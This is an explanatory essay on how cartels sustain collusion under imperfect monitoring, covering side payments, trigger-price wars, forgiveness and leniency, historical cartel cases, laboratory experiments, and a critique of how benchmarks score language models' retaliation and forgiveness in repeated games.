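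For example, suppose two buyers choose independently between two firms. At equal prices, each buyer chooses firm A with probability 0.5, so one firm wins both buyers half the time. If A gives a small discount that raises the probability to 0.55, one firm wins both with probability 0.505, so the likelihood ratio of that outcome with and without the discount is 1.01. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in a large class of such markets, joint punishment cannot sustain any price above the competitive level, whatever the discount factor. They assume that total demand does not depend on price and that each firm's expected sales respond smoothly to its price. A small amount of collusion becomes possible if total demand responds slightly to price.

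But the sales figures contain better evidence than the price-war rule uses. The probability that A in particular wins both buyers rises from 0.25 to 0.3025, a ratio of 1.21. A cartel can use this evidence by making the firm that sold too much compensate the firm that sold too little.

The calculation changes if a suspected firm compensates the other. Suppose the signal points at one firm, with probability 0.5 if that firm is guilty and 0.05 if it is innocent, and the suspect pays the other firm 8.9. Cheating then raises the probability of having to pay by 0.45, which costs 4 on average and removes the gain from cheating. Honest firms still pay after false alarms, but this only moves money within the cartel. Each receives as often as it pays, so average profit stays at 10. With larger payments, the scheme would work even if the signal were only 1.5 times as likely to point at a guilty firm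 as at an innocent one. Firms must also be patient enough to pay rather than leave the cartel, which takes a discount factor of about 0.69 when the payment is 8.9.

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's scheme, each firm pays a levy, a fixed sum for every unit it sells, and the other members share the money. With two firms, a firm that takes a sale from its rival pays the levy instead of receiving it, so each firm sets its price as if its cost per unit had risen by twice the levy. The higher the levy, the higher the price each firm chooses in its own interest. If a firm refuses to pay, the cartel ends.

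Firms can also respond to suspected cheating by having the suspect give up market share to the others for a while. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved the general case in 1994, and Pai and colleagues cite their proof as the classic result for signals that everyone sees. If those signals make it statistically possible to tell one player's cheating from another's, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation, however noisy the signals are.

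### When faster information makes collusion harder

A quick response helps a cartel when prices are visible but can hurt it when they are hidden. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) analyse two firms that sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. Neither firm sees the other's output, but both see the market price, which depends on their total output and on noise. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion is impossible if information arrives continuously, without sudden events, if firms can react to it quickly, and if each firm's output affects the price only through the total.

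In the two-price game, cheating is harder to deter when firms set prices more often. Suppose a month of cheating would shift the month's average signal by two standard deviations of its normal random variation, and the firms discount profit by 5 per cent a month. If they set prices monthly and punish jointly, they can average 9.99. If they set prices daily, one day of cheating shifts that day's average signal by only 0.37 standard deviations, because the noise has less time to average out, and the most they can earn falls to about 8.1. If they set prices hourly, they are back at 6. They could avoid most false alarms by reacting only to extreme signals, but an hour of cheating would so rarely produce one that the threat of punishment would deter nobody.

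Sannikov and Skrzypacz show why the hourly firms couldn't sustain an agreement to judge each month as a whole. A firm that has seen three good weeks knows that a price war is now unlikely, so it can cheat in the fourth. After three bad weeks, both firms have a reason to hold back output to improve the month's figures, but each would rather leave part of that to the other. Since each firm expects its rival to help by holding back output later, it has even more reason to overproduce at the start.

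Side payments do not solve this problem, because a low price is equally strong evidence against both firms. If A has to pay B whenever the price is low, A has a reason to restrain its output, but B has a reason to overproduce so that it collects the payment.

None of the impossibility theorem's conditions holds everywhere. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that some cooperation survives however often firms act if cheating comes to light through sudden events, such as a customer showing one firm the other's invoice. In a laboratory experiment, *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output when prices were a noisy signal. Being able to react quickly no longer helped players collude, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

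Sannikov and Skrzypacz illustrate their result with the lysine cartel, which at first agreed only on a price. According to Harrington's *How Do Cartels Operate?* (2006), the price rose to 98 cents a pound after the agreement of late 1992 but fell to 68 cents by March 1993. European members blamed Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American producer, for the fall. Mark Whitacre of ADM answered that "one can point a lot of fingers". ADM was in fact overproducing, but nobody could show this from the market price.

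### How cartels watched their members

The lysine producers then agreed on a sales quota for each firm. Every member reported its sales to an executive at Ajinomoto, the largest producer, who prepared monthly scorecards for the group. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less. Two of the three conditions for impossibility no longer held, since the cartel now had figures for each company and looked at them only once a month. Terrance Wilson of ADM told a meeting in March 1994 that if he could be sure of his 67,000 tons, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for". ADM sold 68,334 tons that year. Harrington judges that the cartel was highly effective from the quota agreement in late 1993 onward.

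Other cartels made similar arrangements. Harrington studied about 20 cartels that the European Commission ruled against, nearly all between 2000 and 2004, and found that they worked much harder to monitor sales than prices. An executive connected with the copper tube cartel explained that "if there was allocation of volumes, prices would follow". Some firms also collected price information, usually from their own sales staff, and one member of the plasterboard cartel received it daily. In the citric acid cartel, five producers reported their sales every month to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, and Swiss auditors checked the figures. After a meeting in November 1991, Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons of citric acid from ADM.

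*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) quotes the International Steel Agreement of 1926, which fined a country 4 dollars for every ton above its quota and paid it 2 dollars for every ton below.

These systems mostly relied on the members' own figures, and a firm that had sold too much could save money by hiding some of its sales. Auditors only partly solve this because, as Harrington and Skrzypacz point out, a firm can prove with an invoice that it made a sale, but it can't prove that it made no others. In their 2011 model, a cartel could still get honest reports. Members pay a levy on the sales they report, and the lower the reported total, the more likely the cartel is to break up. A firm that hides a ton saves the levy on it but makes a breakup more likely. Firms don't gain by exaggerating either, because the total might then exceed what the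 market could have bought.

When firms report honestly, a low total means only that demand was low, but the cartel must still face some risk of breaking up. This again punishes every firm for a false alarm, so the cartel can last only if demand is not too unpredictable. In the simplest version, total sales are equally likely to fall anywhere between a lowest and a highest level, and the highest can be at most three times the lowest for a cartel of three firms, twice for four, and 1.67 times for five, the number in the lysine cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz think most cartels would meet this condition, since firms can foresee much of the variation in demand for such commodities. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes another mechanism for cartels that observe none of their members' prices, sales or costs.

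Real cartel members did not always report honestly. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". Another producer, Cheil, told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading figures. In the carbonless paper cartel, however, the Commission compared members' reports with their real sales and found the reports accurate. Collusion in lysine continued despite the false figures, so a cartel can evidently tolerate some error, though nobody has measured how much.

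Case files like these cannot show that monitoring made the cartels last. Harrington warns that he could study only cartels that the authorities had discovered and successfully prosecuted, and these may be unusual. The lysine producers provide a rare before-and-after comparison, but they started sharing out sales and monitoring them at the same time, so either change could explain the recovery.

Levenstein and Suslow reviewed many studies of cartels, including legal ones. They found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many broke up within a year and some survived for decades. Successful cartels invested in joint sales agencies or regular reporting and avoided relying on price wars. Cheating and poor monitoring ended cartels only occasionally, less often than new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow caution that the samples are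 not random and that it is hard to tell from large comparative studies why a cartel failed. Firms that expect to be unable to monitor one another may also never form a cartel, so studies of cartels would miss them.

Cartels often have more members than the textbook condition on patience predicts, and the need to share sales data may explain why. *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* (Garrod and Olczak, 2016) reports medians of between six and ten members in several American samples and five in a European one. In its model, firms can collude without talking, which is usually legal but exposes them to price wars set off by false alarms, or they can secretly exchange sales data and risk a fine. Colluding without talking works fairly well for two similar firms. As the number of firms grows, the price wars become longer and more frequent, and illegally exchanging data becomes more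 attractive. Consistent with this, the paper cites many laboratory studies in which more than two firms, unable to communicate, failed to raise prices above the competitive level.

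## Does a cartel need forgiveness?

A cartel does not need forgiveness if its members see every price and are patient enough for grim trigger to deter them, because the threatened price war never starts. When prices are hidden, false alarms start price wars even though no firm has cheated, and the firms' profits depend on how often these wars start and how long they last.

### The trigger price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how such a cartel behaves over time. Their firms, like those of Sannikov and Skrzypacz, choose how much to produce and see the market price but not one another's output. The firms agree on a restricted output for each member and a trigger price. They keep to the restricted outputs until the market price drops below the trigger. Then, for an agreed period, they all produce the larger amounts they would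 choose in ordinary competition, after which they return to the restricted outputs.

That return is automatic forgiveness. A tit-for-tat player resumes cooperation only after its partner does, but these firms resume it on the agreed date whatever the price did during the war. Since they all see the same price and count the same weeks, they start and end the price war together.

The cartel has to set the trigger and the length of the war so that the expected loss from a higher chance of war just outweighs a firm's profit from producing a little more than its share. Green and Porter add that in the most profitable arrangement, the firms aim for a price below the full monopoly price, giving up some profit in normal times so that they need fewer and shorter wars.

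In the model, a healthy cartel's prices collapse, stay low for a while and then jump back, even though nobody has cheated. This result changed how economists read price records. Many had taken the same pattern as a sign that a cartel was trying to form and failing, and some had argued that the authorities therefore had no need to step in.

### How long should a price war last?

We can quantify this with the two-signal example from the last section. A bad signal occurs with probability p = 0.05 if both firms keep the high price and q = 0.5 if one cuts its price, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose every bad signal starts a price war in which both firms charge the Nash price for k periods.

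Let E be what the cartel is worth to each firm at the start of a peaceful period, over and above earning 6 for ever. The peaceful period itself adds 4. After it, peace continues with probability 1 − p. With probability p the firms first sit through k periods that add nothing. So

E = 4 + δ(1 − p)E + δp·δᵏE.

A war costs each firm W = E − δᵏE. As before, the threat works if δ(q − p)W is at least 4.

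| Length of each war | Average profit per period if nobody cheats | Expected loss from a cut that earns 4 | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.82 | 1.63 | no |
| 2 periods | 9.66 | 3.05 | no |
| 3 periods | 9.52 | 4.30 | yes |
| 5 periods | 9.29 | 6.37 | yes |
| 10 periods | 8.90 | 9.94 | yes |
| 20 periods | 8.49 | 13.63 | yes |
| For ever | 8.05 | 17.54 | yes |

The threat of permanent war is enough to sustain this cartel until the first false alarm, which comes after 20 periods on average and ends collusion for good. The firms earn an average of 8.05 per period. If wars last only three periods, they recur, but collusion resumes after each one and the firms average 9.52. Forgiveness therefore adds about 1.5 per period, more than a third of what the firms could gain by colluding.

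With two-period price wars, each firm has a reason to cut its price, because a cut earns 4 now and has an expected cost of only 3.05. Each firm therefore cuts, expecting the other to do the same, and earns 6 instead of the 9.66 they would average if both kept to the agreement. Shortening the war raises the cartel's profit until the war is one period too short to deter cuts, and then collusion stops.

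The better the firms detect cheating, the sooner they can forgive it. If a price cut produced a bad signal only a quarter of the time instead of half, the shortest price war that deters cheating would last nine periods, and the average profit would fall to 8.96. A cartel that often misses cheating needs longer punishments to deter it, and it loses profit to those punishments whenever there is a false alarm.

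Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, found a similar trade-off in games where players may revise their choices until a deadline and only the final choices count. Punishment that is too mild doesn't deter defection, but punishment that is too harsh makes it hard to return to cooperation. Their strategies punish for a limited time and then return to the cooperative plan, and in simulations they coped better with errors than grim trigger did.

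### Leniency can do the same job

The table assumes that every bad signal starts a war. If the firms instead use the public lottery from the last section to start a permanent war after only 13 per cent of bad signals, they reach the maximum of 9.56 per period without ever forgiving. Three-period wars after 92 per cent of bad signals also give 9.56.

So under noise a cartel needs some leniency or forgiveness to earn much. In this example, it can trade one for the other without earning less.

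The leniency has to be unpredictable, though, as it does when prices are visible. The firms must also agree on whether to excuse a bad signal, because otherwise one keeps its price high while the other starts a price war. Few businessmen would use a lottery to decide on a price war. A lower trigger price has a similar effect, since the firms then ignore mild slumps and react only to severe ones. Agreeing on an end date for the price war is simpler still.

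### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Noise causes a different problem when each player reacts to the other's last move instead of a signal that both see. Suppose both firms in the pricing game play tit-for-tat with visible prices, and in round 2 firm A's software posts the low price by mistake. The prices in later rounds depend on the strategy the firms share.

| Both firms play | Round 2 (A's mistake) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
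|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A cuts | B cuts | A cuts | B cuts | A cuts |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | A cuts | B cuts | both high | both high | both high |
| Perfect tit-for-tat | A cuts | both cut | both high | both high | both high |
| Grim trigger | A cuts | both cut | both cut | both cut | both cut |

After a mistake, two tit-for-tat firms take turns undercutting each other until another mistake interrupts them. Each earns 14 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 8 instead of the 10 it would earn if both kept the high price. If errors keep occurring, however rarely, the pair spends a quarter of its time in the long run at each of the four price combinations, and the average is again 8. Both firms forgive constantly, but forgiveness alone doesn't stop the cycle. Each returns to the high price one round after punishing, just as the other starts a punishment of its own.

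Generous tit-for-tat uses leniency to end cycles of retaliation. A generous player copies its partner's cooperation but sometimes answers a defection with cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single defection gains 2 points (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next round if the partner punishes it (0 instead of 3). If the partner lets defections pass with probability g, a patient player has no reason to defect as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most one third. At one third, a mistake leads to two further defections on average before a player lets one pass. Many tests of AI agents would count this leniency as forgiveness.

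In the pricing game, a price cut gains a firm 4 and the punishment costs it 8. Very patient firms can therefore let up to half of all cuts pass without making cuts profitable, and firms with a discount factor of 0.95 can let about 47 per cent pass. If firms forgive at exactly the maximum rate for their discount factor, a firm loses nothing by punishing a cut. Under plain tit-for-tat, a patient firm did better by letting the cut pass.

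Contrite tit-for-tat works through forgiveness and a change in the offender's behaviour. A firm that cuts its price by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and its rival then returns to the high price. This works when the cut comes from an error in the firm's own software, because the offender has to know that it offended. If B wrongly believes that A has cut, A sees B's punishment as an unprovoked attack, and the echo of retaliation can begin.

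Under perfect tit-for-tat, a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a mistake, both firms cut prices for one round and then raise them again together. This amounts to Green and Porter's scheme with a one-period price war, which is too short to deter undercutting in the pricing game.

### Would the firms call the war off?

At the start of a three-period war, each firm in the example could gain about 10 if they agreed to skip it. Both know that nobody cheated. Two firms that managed to agree on a trigger price would presumably also negotiate a way out of the war, and if each expects this, the threat of war no longer deters cheating.

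As in Friedman's model, no firm gains by pulling out of the war by itself, but the firms could still decide together to stop. Green and Porter think such a complicated scheme would normally need an explicit agreement, although firms could in principle arrive at the scheme without talking. Firms that never talk can't easily call off a war, but they can't easily set its end date either.

One reply is that the firms would be cancelling the war to earn profits that are possible only if they fight wars. If they cancel this one, they will expect to cancel the next, so price cuts will be profitable and both firms will end up back at 6. The objector can answer that the firms might agree to a single exception. But they would have the same reason to make another exception next time, and both would know it. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how cancelling one war would change what the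 firms expect about later ones, which the model doesn't specify.

An agreement fails Farrell and Maskin's basic test if, at any point in it, all the parties would prefer to jump to another point in the same agreement. An agreement that includes a joint price war fails because, during the war, every firm would rather be at peace. Forgiveness reduces the temptation to call off the war but doesn't remove it. Each firm would gain 41 from calling off a permanent war and 10 from calling off a three-period war.

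A punishment passes the test if somebody profits from it. Suppose firm B has openly cut its price and must now keep its price high for one period while A undercuts it. A earns 14 and B earns 2, so A has no reason to call off the punishment. If B refuses and cuts its price as well, it earns 6 instead of 2 but faces the same punishment in the next period. At a discount factor of 0.5 or more, B prefers to accept the punishment, and the prospect of it deters B from cutting its price in the first place. This is contrite tit-for-tat again, and it also fixes the weakness of plain tit-for-tat, because A can punish B without setting off a cycle of retaliation.

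A cartel can punish only the cheater if it knows who cheated. The firms in Green and Porter's model don't know, and they have no way to punish one member alone. The lysine and citric acid cartels had sales figures for each member, so they had less need of a price war that everyone would want to stop.

### The railroad cartel

The best-known evidence on price wars comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railroads that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The cartel was legal at the time, so it could publish official rates and give each railroad a share of the traffic. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) describes the data, which cover 328 weeks and between three and five railroads. The official grain rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds and ranged from 12.5 to 40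 cents.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether changes in demand and cost alone could explain these movements, or whether the railroads had also switched between colluding and competing. His statistical test rejected the explanation based on demand and cost alone. By his estimates, the cartel held in 246 of the 328 weeks. The figure is 203 according to reports in the trade press and the *Chicago Tribune*, and 251 according to Mariuzzo and Walsh, who used a Senate report of 1893. The price wars came in clusters. Porter found none in 1880 or 1883, but they took up half of 1881 and half of 1885.

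Green and Porter illustrate their theory with an industry that has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each peaceful week and fights for ten weeks at a time, which makes about one war a year. They say that Porter's estimates for the railroads are roughly the same. (At that rate, a calm year such as 1880 has a chance of about 27 per cent, so the clusters don't count against the theory.)

If the theory is right, bad luck should have started the wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found "some support" for the theory. He used figures for individual railroads to construct four signs of cheating, such as an unusually high market share for one railroad. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence that any of these signs set off a war, but unexpected changes in demand did. Mariuzzo and Walsh confirmed this by comparing the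 grain prices that New York traders had expected with the later prices. They found that the cartel broke down after the traders had been wrong.

That is close to what Green and Porter predicted, but it is puzzling because these railroads had agreed market shares. A railroad carrying more than its allotment is better evidence of cheating than a general slump, so a cartel that used its information well should have reacted to deviations from those shares.

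Other researchers think the low prices were less deliberate. Ships competed with the railroads for grain whenever the Great Lakes were free of ice, and the working paper *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* shows that the cartel tended to lower its official rate in the weeks before the lakes opened. Even a perfectly disciplined cartel might have had to do this. The paper also finds that new competitors contributed to the price cuts. *The JEC Revisited* goes further and describes the cartel as at best partly successful, with frequent breakdowns and new agreements. It attributes the breakdowns to the railroads' heavy debts, and notes that an express-delivery cartel of the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns.

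The railroads did not play grim trigger, since they went back to high rates several times. It is harder to say whether they had planned to. Prices would fall, stay low and recover in the same way whether the firms had fixed the length of the price war beforehand or had fallen out and later negotiated a new deal. In the second case, the cartel would have broken down and re-formed, and the promise of a return to high rates would not have been part of the threat. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare course on industrial organisation warns of a related difficulty with repeated games: the same conditions can lead to a great many equilibria, so one cannot always infer the conditions firms faced from what they did.

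### Lenient students

Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the experimenter sets the conditions and knows which defections were errors. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran experiments with a noisy prisoner's dilemma. In the main sessions, subjects played one of four versions, which differed in how many points a cooperator's partner gained for each point the cooperator gave up. In one version the partner gained two points, and doubling that version's payoffs and adding 6 to each gives exactly the payoffs of the pricing game.

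To identify the subjects' strategies, Fudenberg and colleagues drew up a list of 20, partly from what subjects wrote about their own play. They assumed that each person stuck to one strategy apart from occasional slips, and calculated which mixture of strategies made it most likely that subjects would choose as they did in the last four games of each session. They tested the method on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and it recovered the correct share of each strategy.

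In the version that matches the pricing game, 62 per cent of subjects used lenient strategies and only 29 per cent used forgiving ones. The two most common strategies were lenient forms of grim trigger. An estimated 28 per cent of subjects gave up on their partner for good after three bad rounds in a row, and 18 per cent did so after two. When the benefit was four times the cost, the lenient share was about the same, at 63 per cent, but the forgiving share rose to 57 per cent. This makes sense in theory, because losing a round of cooperation is a larger punishment when cooperation is worth more, so fewer rounds of punishment are enough.

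Fudenberg and colleagues then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mixture of strategies their subjects used.

| Strategy | Lenient | Forgiving | Benefit twice the cost | Benefit four times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | no | no | 8.40 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | no | yes | 8.71 | 29.01 |
| Grim trigger after three bad rounds | yes | no | 9.02 | 29.23 |
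| Tit-for-2-tats | yes | yes | 8.69 | 29.67 |
| Always defect | – | – | 8.53 | 21.04 |

With the larger benefit, adding either leniency or forgiveness to grim trigger raises its earnings by more than a fifth, and adding both raises them very little more, much as the cartel could choose between a lottery and a short war. With the smaller benefit, the lenient but unforgiving strategy earned the most of the five, though the differences were small. All these earnings are against a particular group of students, many of whom always defected.

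When Fudenberg and colleagues added generous tit-for-tat to the list of strategies, most lenient subjects seemed to count their partner's defections instead of letting some pass by chance. Counting is predictable, so others can exploit it. Unless there is an error, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes a tit-for-2-tats player, so tit-for-2-tats was not an equilibrium in any version. Hardly anyone exploited lenient partners. In the version that matches the pricing game, the best strategy for doing so would have earned about 5 per cent more than the best cooperative one, but nobody appears to have used it. Perfect tit-for-tat, the favourite of evolutionary theorists, was not played by anyone either, even in the version where it was an equilibrium.

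In the version with the largest benefit, subjects showed the most mercy at the middle error rate. They let 42 per cent of first defections pass when there were no errors, 77 per cent when one move in sixteen was an error, and 66 per cent when one in eight was. Forgiveness rose from 19 to 47 per cent, then fell to 32 per cent. Fudenberg and colleagues call the drop at the highest error rate surprising and leave it unexplained. Camerer and others successfully replicated their study in 2016 as part of a check on laboratory economics.

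The low share of forgiving strategies probably understates how forgiving people were. Games lasted about eight rounds on average, which is too short to distinguish a player who punishes forever from one who punishes for four or five rounds. The estimates therefore count both as grim. They would also have classed a firm that fought the three-period price wars in the pricing example as unforgiving.

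## How do game tests of AI agents score retaliation and forgiveness?

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber separated leniency from forgiveness in their student participants by measuring leniency in the round right after a partner's first defection and forgiveness in the rounds after cooperation had broken down. Researchers who test language models mostly just count how often a model cooperates in the round after its partner cooperated, and how often it cooperates in the round after its partner defected.

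Affonso calculated both numbers for 25 models from seven developers, using ten cooperation games from a larger set of 38. Four were prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three had players pay into a common fund, and three were other dilemmas, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The prompt gave each model the rules, the full record of play and the number of rounds, usually ten. The two moves had neutral names such as J and F, so a model could not pick the one that sounded nicer. Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played one another, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, five times for each pairing in each game. Nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each.

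| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated (%) | Cooperates after partner defected (%) | Difference | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 88.3 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 83.3 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 70.7 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 48.9 | moderate reciprocator |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | −7.9 | anti-reciprocator |
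| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | unconditional defector |

### Two names for one number

Affonso defines a model's forgiveness rate as its chance of cooperating after a defection, and its retaliation rate as its chance of defecting after a defection. A model has only those two moves, so the rates always add up to 100 per cent and either can be calculated from the other. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a forgiveness rate of 4.5 per cent and therefore a retaliation rate of 95.5 per cent.

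Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, define the terms in the same way. They entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies and counted a "forgiven defection" whenever a player cooperated in the turn after its opponent defected, and a "retaliation" whenever it defected then. They conclude that the models are nice, provocable and generous. Since every response to a defection counts as one or the other, a model can become more generous under these definitions only by becoming less provocable.

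What the number measures is leniency. A model that punishes first and forgives afterwards gets a lower score for the punishing move.

The number is also a poor measure of retaliation. GPT-5 Nano defected after 99 per cent of its partners' defections, a higher rate than Claude Opus 4.6's, but it also defected after 98 per cent of its partners' cooperative moves. The measure of reciprocity from the first section accounts for this by taking the difference between the two columns. GPT-5 Nano scores 1 on it and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 88. Together, the two numbers therefore give some information about retaliation, but none about detection, because the prompt includes exactly what each model's partner did. Tests with noisy signals need separate treatment. It is less clear whether the two numbers measure forgiveness.

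### Why grim trigger and tit-for-tat get the same score

The table gives the share of rounds in which four strategies from the earlier sections would cooperate, over ten rounds against each of two scripted partners. One partner always defects, and the other defects only in round 3.

| Strategy | Partner always defects: after a defection | Partner defects once: after the defection | Partner defects once: after cooperation |
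|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Tit-for-2-tats | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Grim trigger after two bad rounds in a row | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Many game tests of AI agents include a partner that always defects. Against this partner, tit-for-tat and grim trigger make the same moves throughout a ten-round game. Tit-for-tat would return to cooperation if the partner did, but the partner never does, so an agent's moves can't show which of the two strategies it is using.

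Against the partner that defects once, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both score zero for "forgiveness", although they behave very differently from round 5 onward. The difference appears in the last column, which shows the score Affonso calls reciprocation. Grim trigger keeps defecting after the partner returns to cooperation, so it cooperates after only two of the partner's eight cooperative moves. A lack of forgiveness therefore lowers the reciprocation score but not the forgiveness score. Other motives, such as greed, also lower the reciprocation score, so a low score doesn't prove that a player holds grudges.

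Some of Affonso's labels don't fit the paper's own definitions. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates after more than 60 per cent of its partner's cooperative moves and after fewer than 10 per cent of its defections. A "grudge-holder" meets the same first condition but cooperates after fewer than 3 per cent of defections. Affonso describes strict reciprocators as close to tit-for-tat and grudge-holders as close to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection, so these definitions make it a grudge-holder. They also make GPT-4.1 a grudge-holder, because it cooperated after only 1.5 per cent of defections, yet the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

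The distinction between the two groups also depends on very few moves. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro, a grudge-holder, after 5 of 181.

Affonso argues that even a small forgiveness rate keeps a pair of models from locking into mutual defection after one offence. This is true in principle, but these games last only ten rounds. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 fell into the cycle in which tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and each forgave 4.5 per cent of defections, the cycle would last about 22 rounds on average.

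LLaMA 3.3 70B has the strangest score, since it cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso warns that an opponent could learn to exploit this by defecting. That may be right, but pooling different games can produce the same pattern in a model that ignores what its partner does. Suppose a model always cooperates 10 per cent of the time in one game and 30 per cent in another. Its partners defect in 40 out of 100 rounds in the first game and 80 out of 100 in the second. Across both games, the model cooperates in 12 of the 80 rounds after its partner cooperated, or 15 per cent, and in 28 of the 120 rounds after its partner defected, or 23 per cent. These rates are almost exactly the same as LLaMA's. Separate scores for each game would be needed to tell whether pooling produced LLaMA's result.

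### Four situations instead of two

Part of the problem is that the two numbers leave out the model's own move in the previous round. Including it gives four situations.

| What happened in the last round | What it means to cooperate now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Keeping cooperation going |
| The player cooperated, the partner defected | Leniency |
| The player defected, the partner cooperated | Forgiveness if the player was punishing, making amends if it defected first |
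| Both defected | An offer to stop fighting |

The usual "forgiveness" score combines the second and fourth rows. The third row shows forgiveness of a partner that has returned to cooperation, but the usual method adds that row to the first.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, report all four rates. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. In six of them, models from OpenAI and Google competed with ten classical strategies in a population of 24 players, and strategies that scored well gained copies for the next phase. Each match could end after any round, with a probability that the models knew. In the seventh tournament, small models from three companies met one another, a random player and a program called Bayesian, which estimates which of four simple strategies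 its opponent is using and plays the best response. This is how often each of them cooperated there, in per cent:

| | Both had cooperated | Only the partner had defected | Only the player had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 15.1 |
| Bayesian | 99.6 | 3.6 | 48.0 | 3.5 |

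These models are old, but the comparison between GPT-4o mini and Bayesian is useful. GPT-4o mini did not retaliate against nearly half of all defections, while Bayesian retaliated against almost all of them. But after a round in which only the agent itself had defected, Bayesian went back to cooperating more often than GPT-4o mini did. A single forgiveness score would have ranked Bayesian as less forgiving without showing that it returned to cooperation more often after its own defections.

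The third column is still ambiguous. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this situation "successful defection" and describe a player that keeps defecting there as exploitative and one that stops as apologetic. Those labels fit a player that defected first, but not a tit-for-tat player that has just punished its partner and now sees the partner cooperating again. One more round of history would distinguish the two cases. If the partner defected two rounds ago and the player retaliated last round, returning to cooperation is forgiveness. If both cooperated two rounds ago, the player defected first. The models also wrote a short reason for each of their nearly 32,000 moves, which might show whether a defection was meant as punishment. Payne and Alloui-Cros had a sample of these reasons classified, but only by whether the model considered how long the match might last and what kind of opponent it faced.

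Their results also show how much a score depends on the opponents. In a tournament with the same 10 per cent chance of ending but mostly classical strategies as opponents, GPT-4o mini let 15.5 per cent of defections pass, a third of its later figure. Gemini 2.5 Flash let 3.4 per cent pass, compared with 9.1 per cent later. When the organisers added a fresh random player in every phase, the figures were 23.4 and 11.0 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret such changes as adaptation, and say that Gemini learned to forgive a random player's defections. But each model began every match with no memory of earlier ones, so it could adapt only to what its current opponent had done so far. A different mix of opponents would change the averages even if the model played the same way.

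That makes it risky to compare the scores of the models Affonso tested. Claude Opus 4.6's score comes from games against fixed strategies, while much of Gemini 3 Flash's comes from games against fifteen other language models and itself.

### Partners that come back

The clearest test of forgiveness uses a partner that defects once and then always cooperates. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten rounds with such a partner, which defected only in the first. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when they changed the order of the options, renamed them, or paid in dollars or coins instead of points.

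They then tested whether GPT-4 had failed to recognise that its partner would cooperate. When they told the model in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. When they instead added a sentence saying that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, an idea they took from Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, it started cooperating again in round 3. The partner had defected in round 1, so GPT-4 now punished the defection for one round instead of permanently.

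Even here, unforgiving play and greed look the same. The scripted partner cooperates whatever GPT-4 does, as firm B did in the six-round example, so a player that wants points should defect throughout. Akata and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that defection can be the equilibrium choice anyway when the final round is known. If the partner punished defection, holding a grudge would lose the model points, and a model that still defected would look more like grim trigger than an opportunist. The experiment also set GPT-4 to give its most likely answer each time, so it shows what GPT-4 would typically do, not how often it would do something else.

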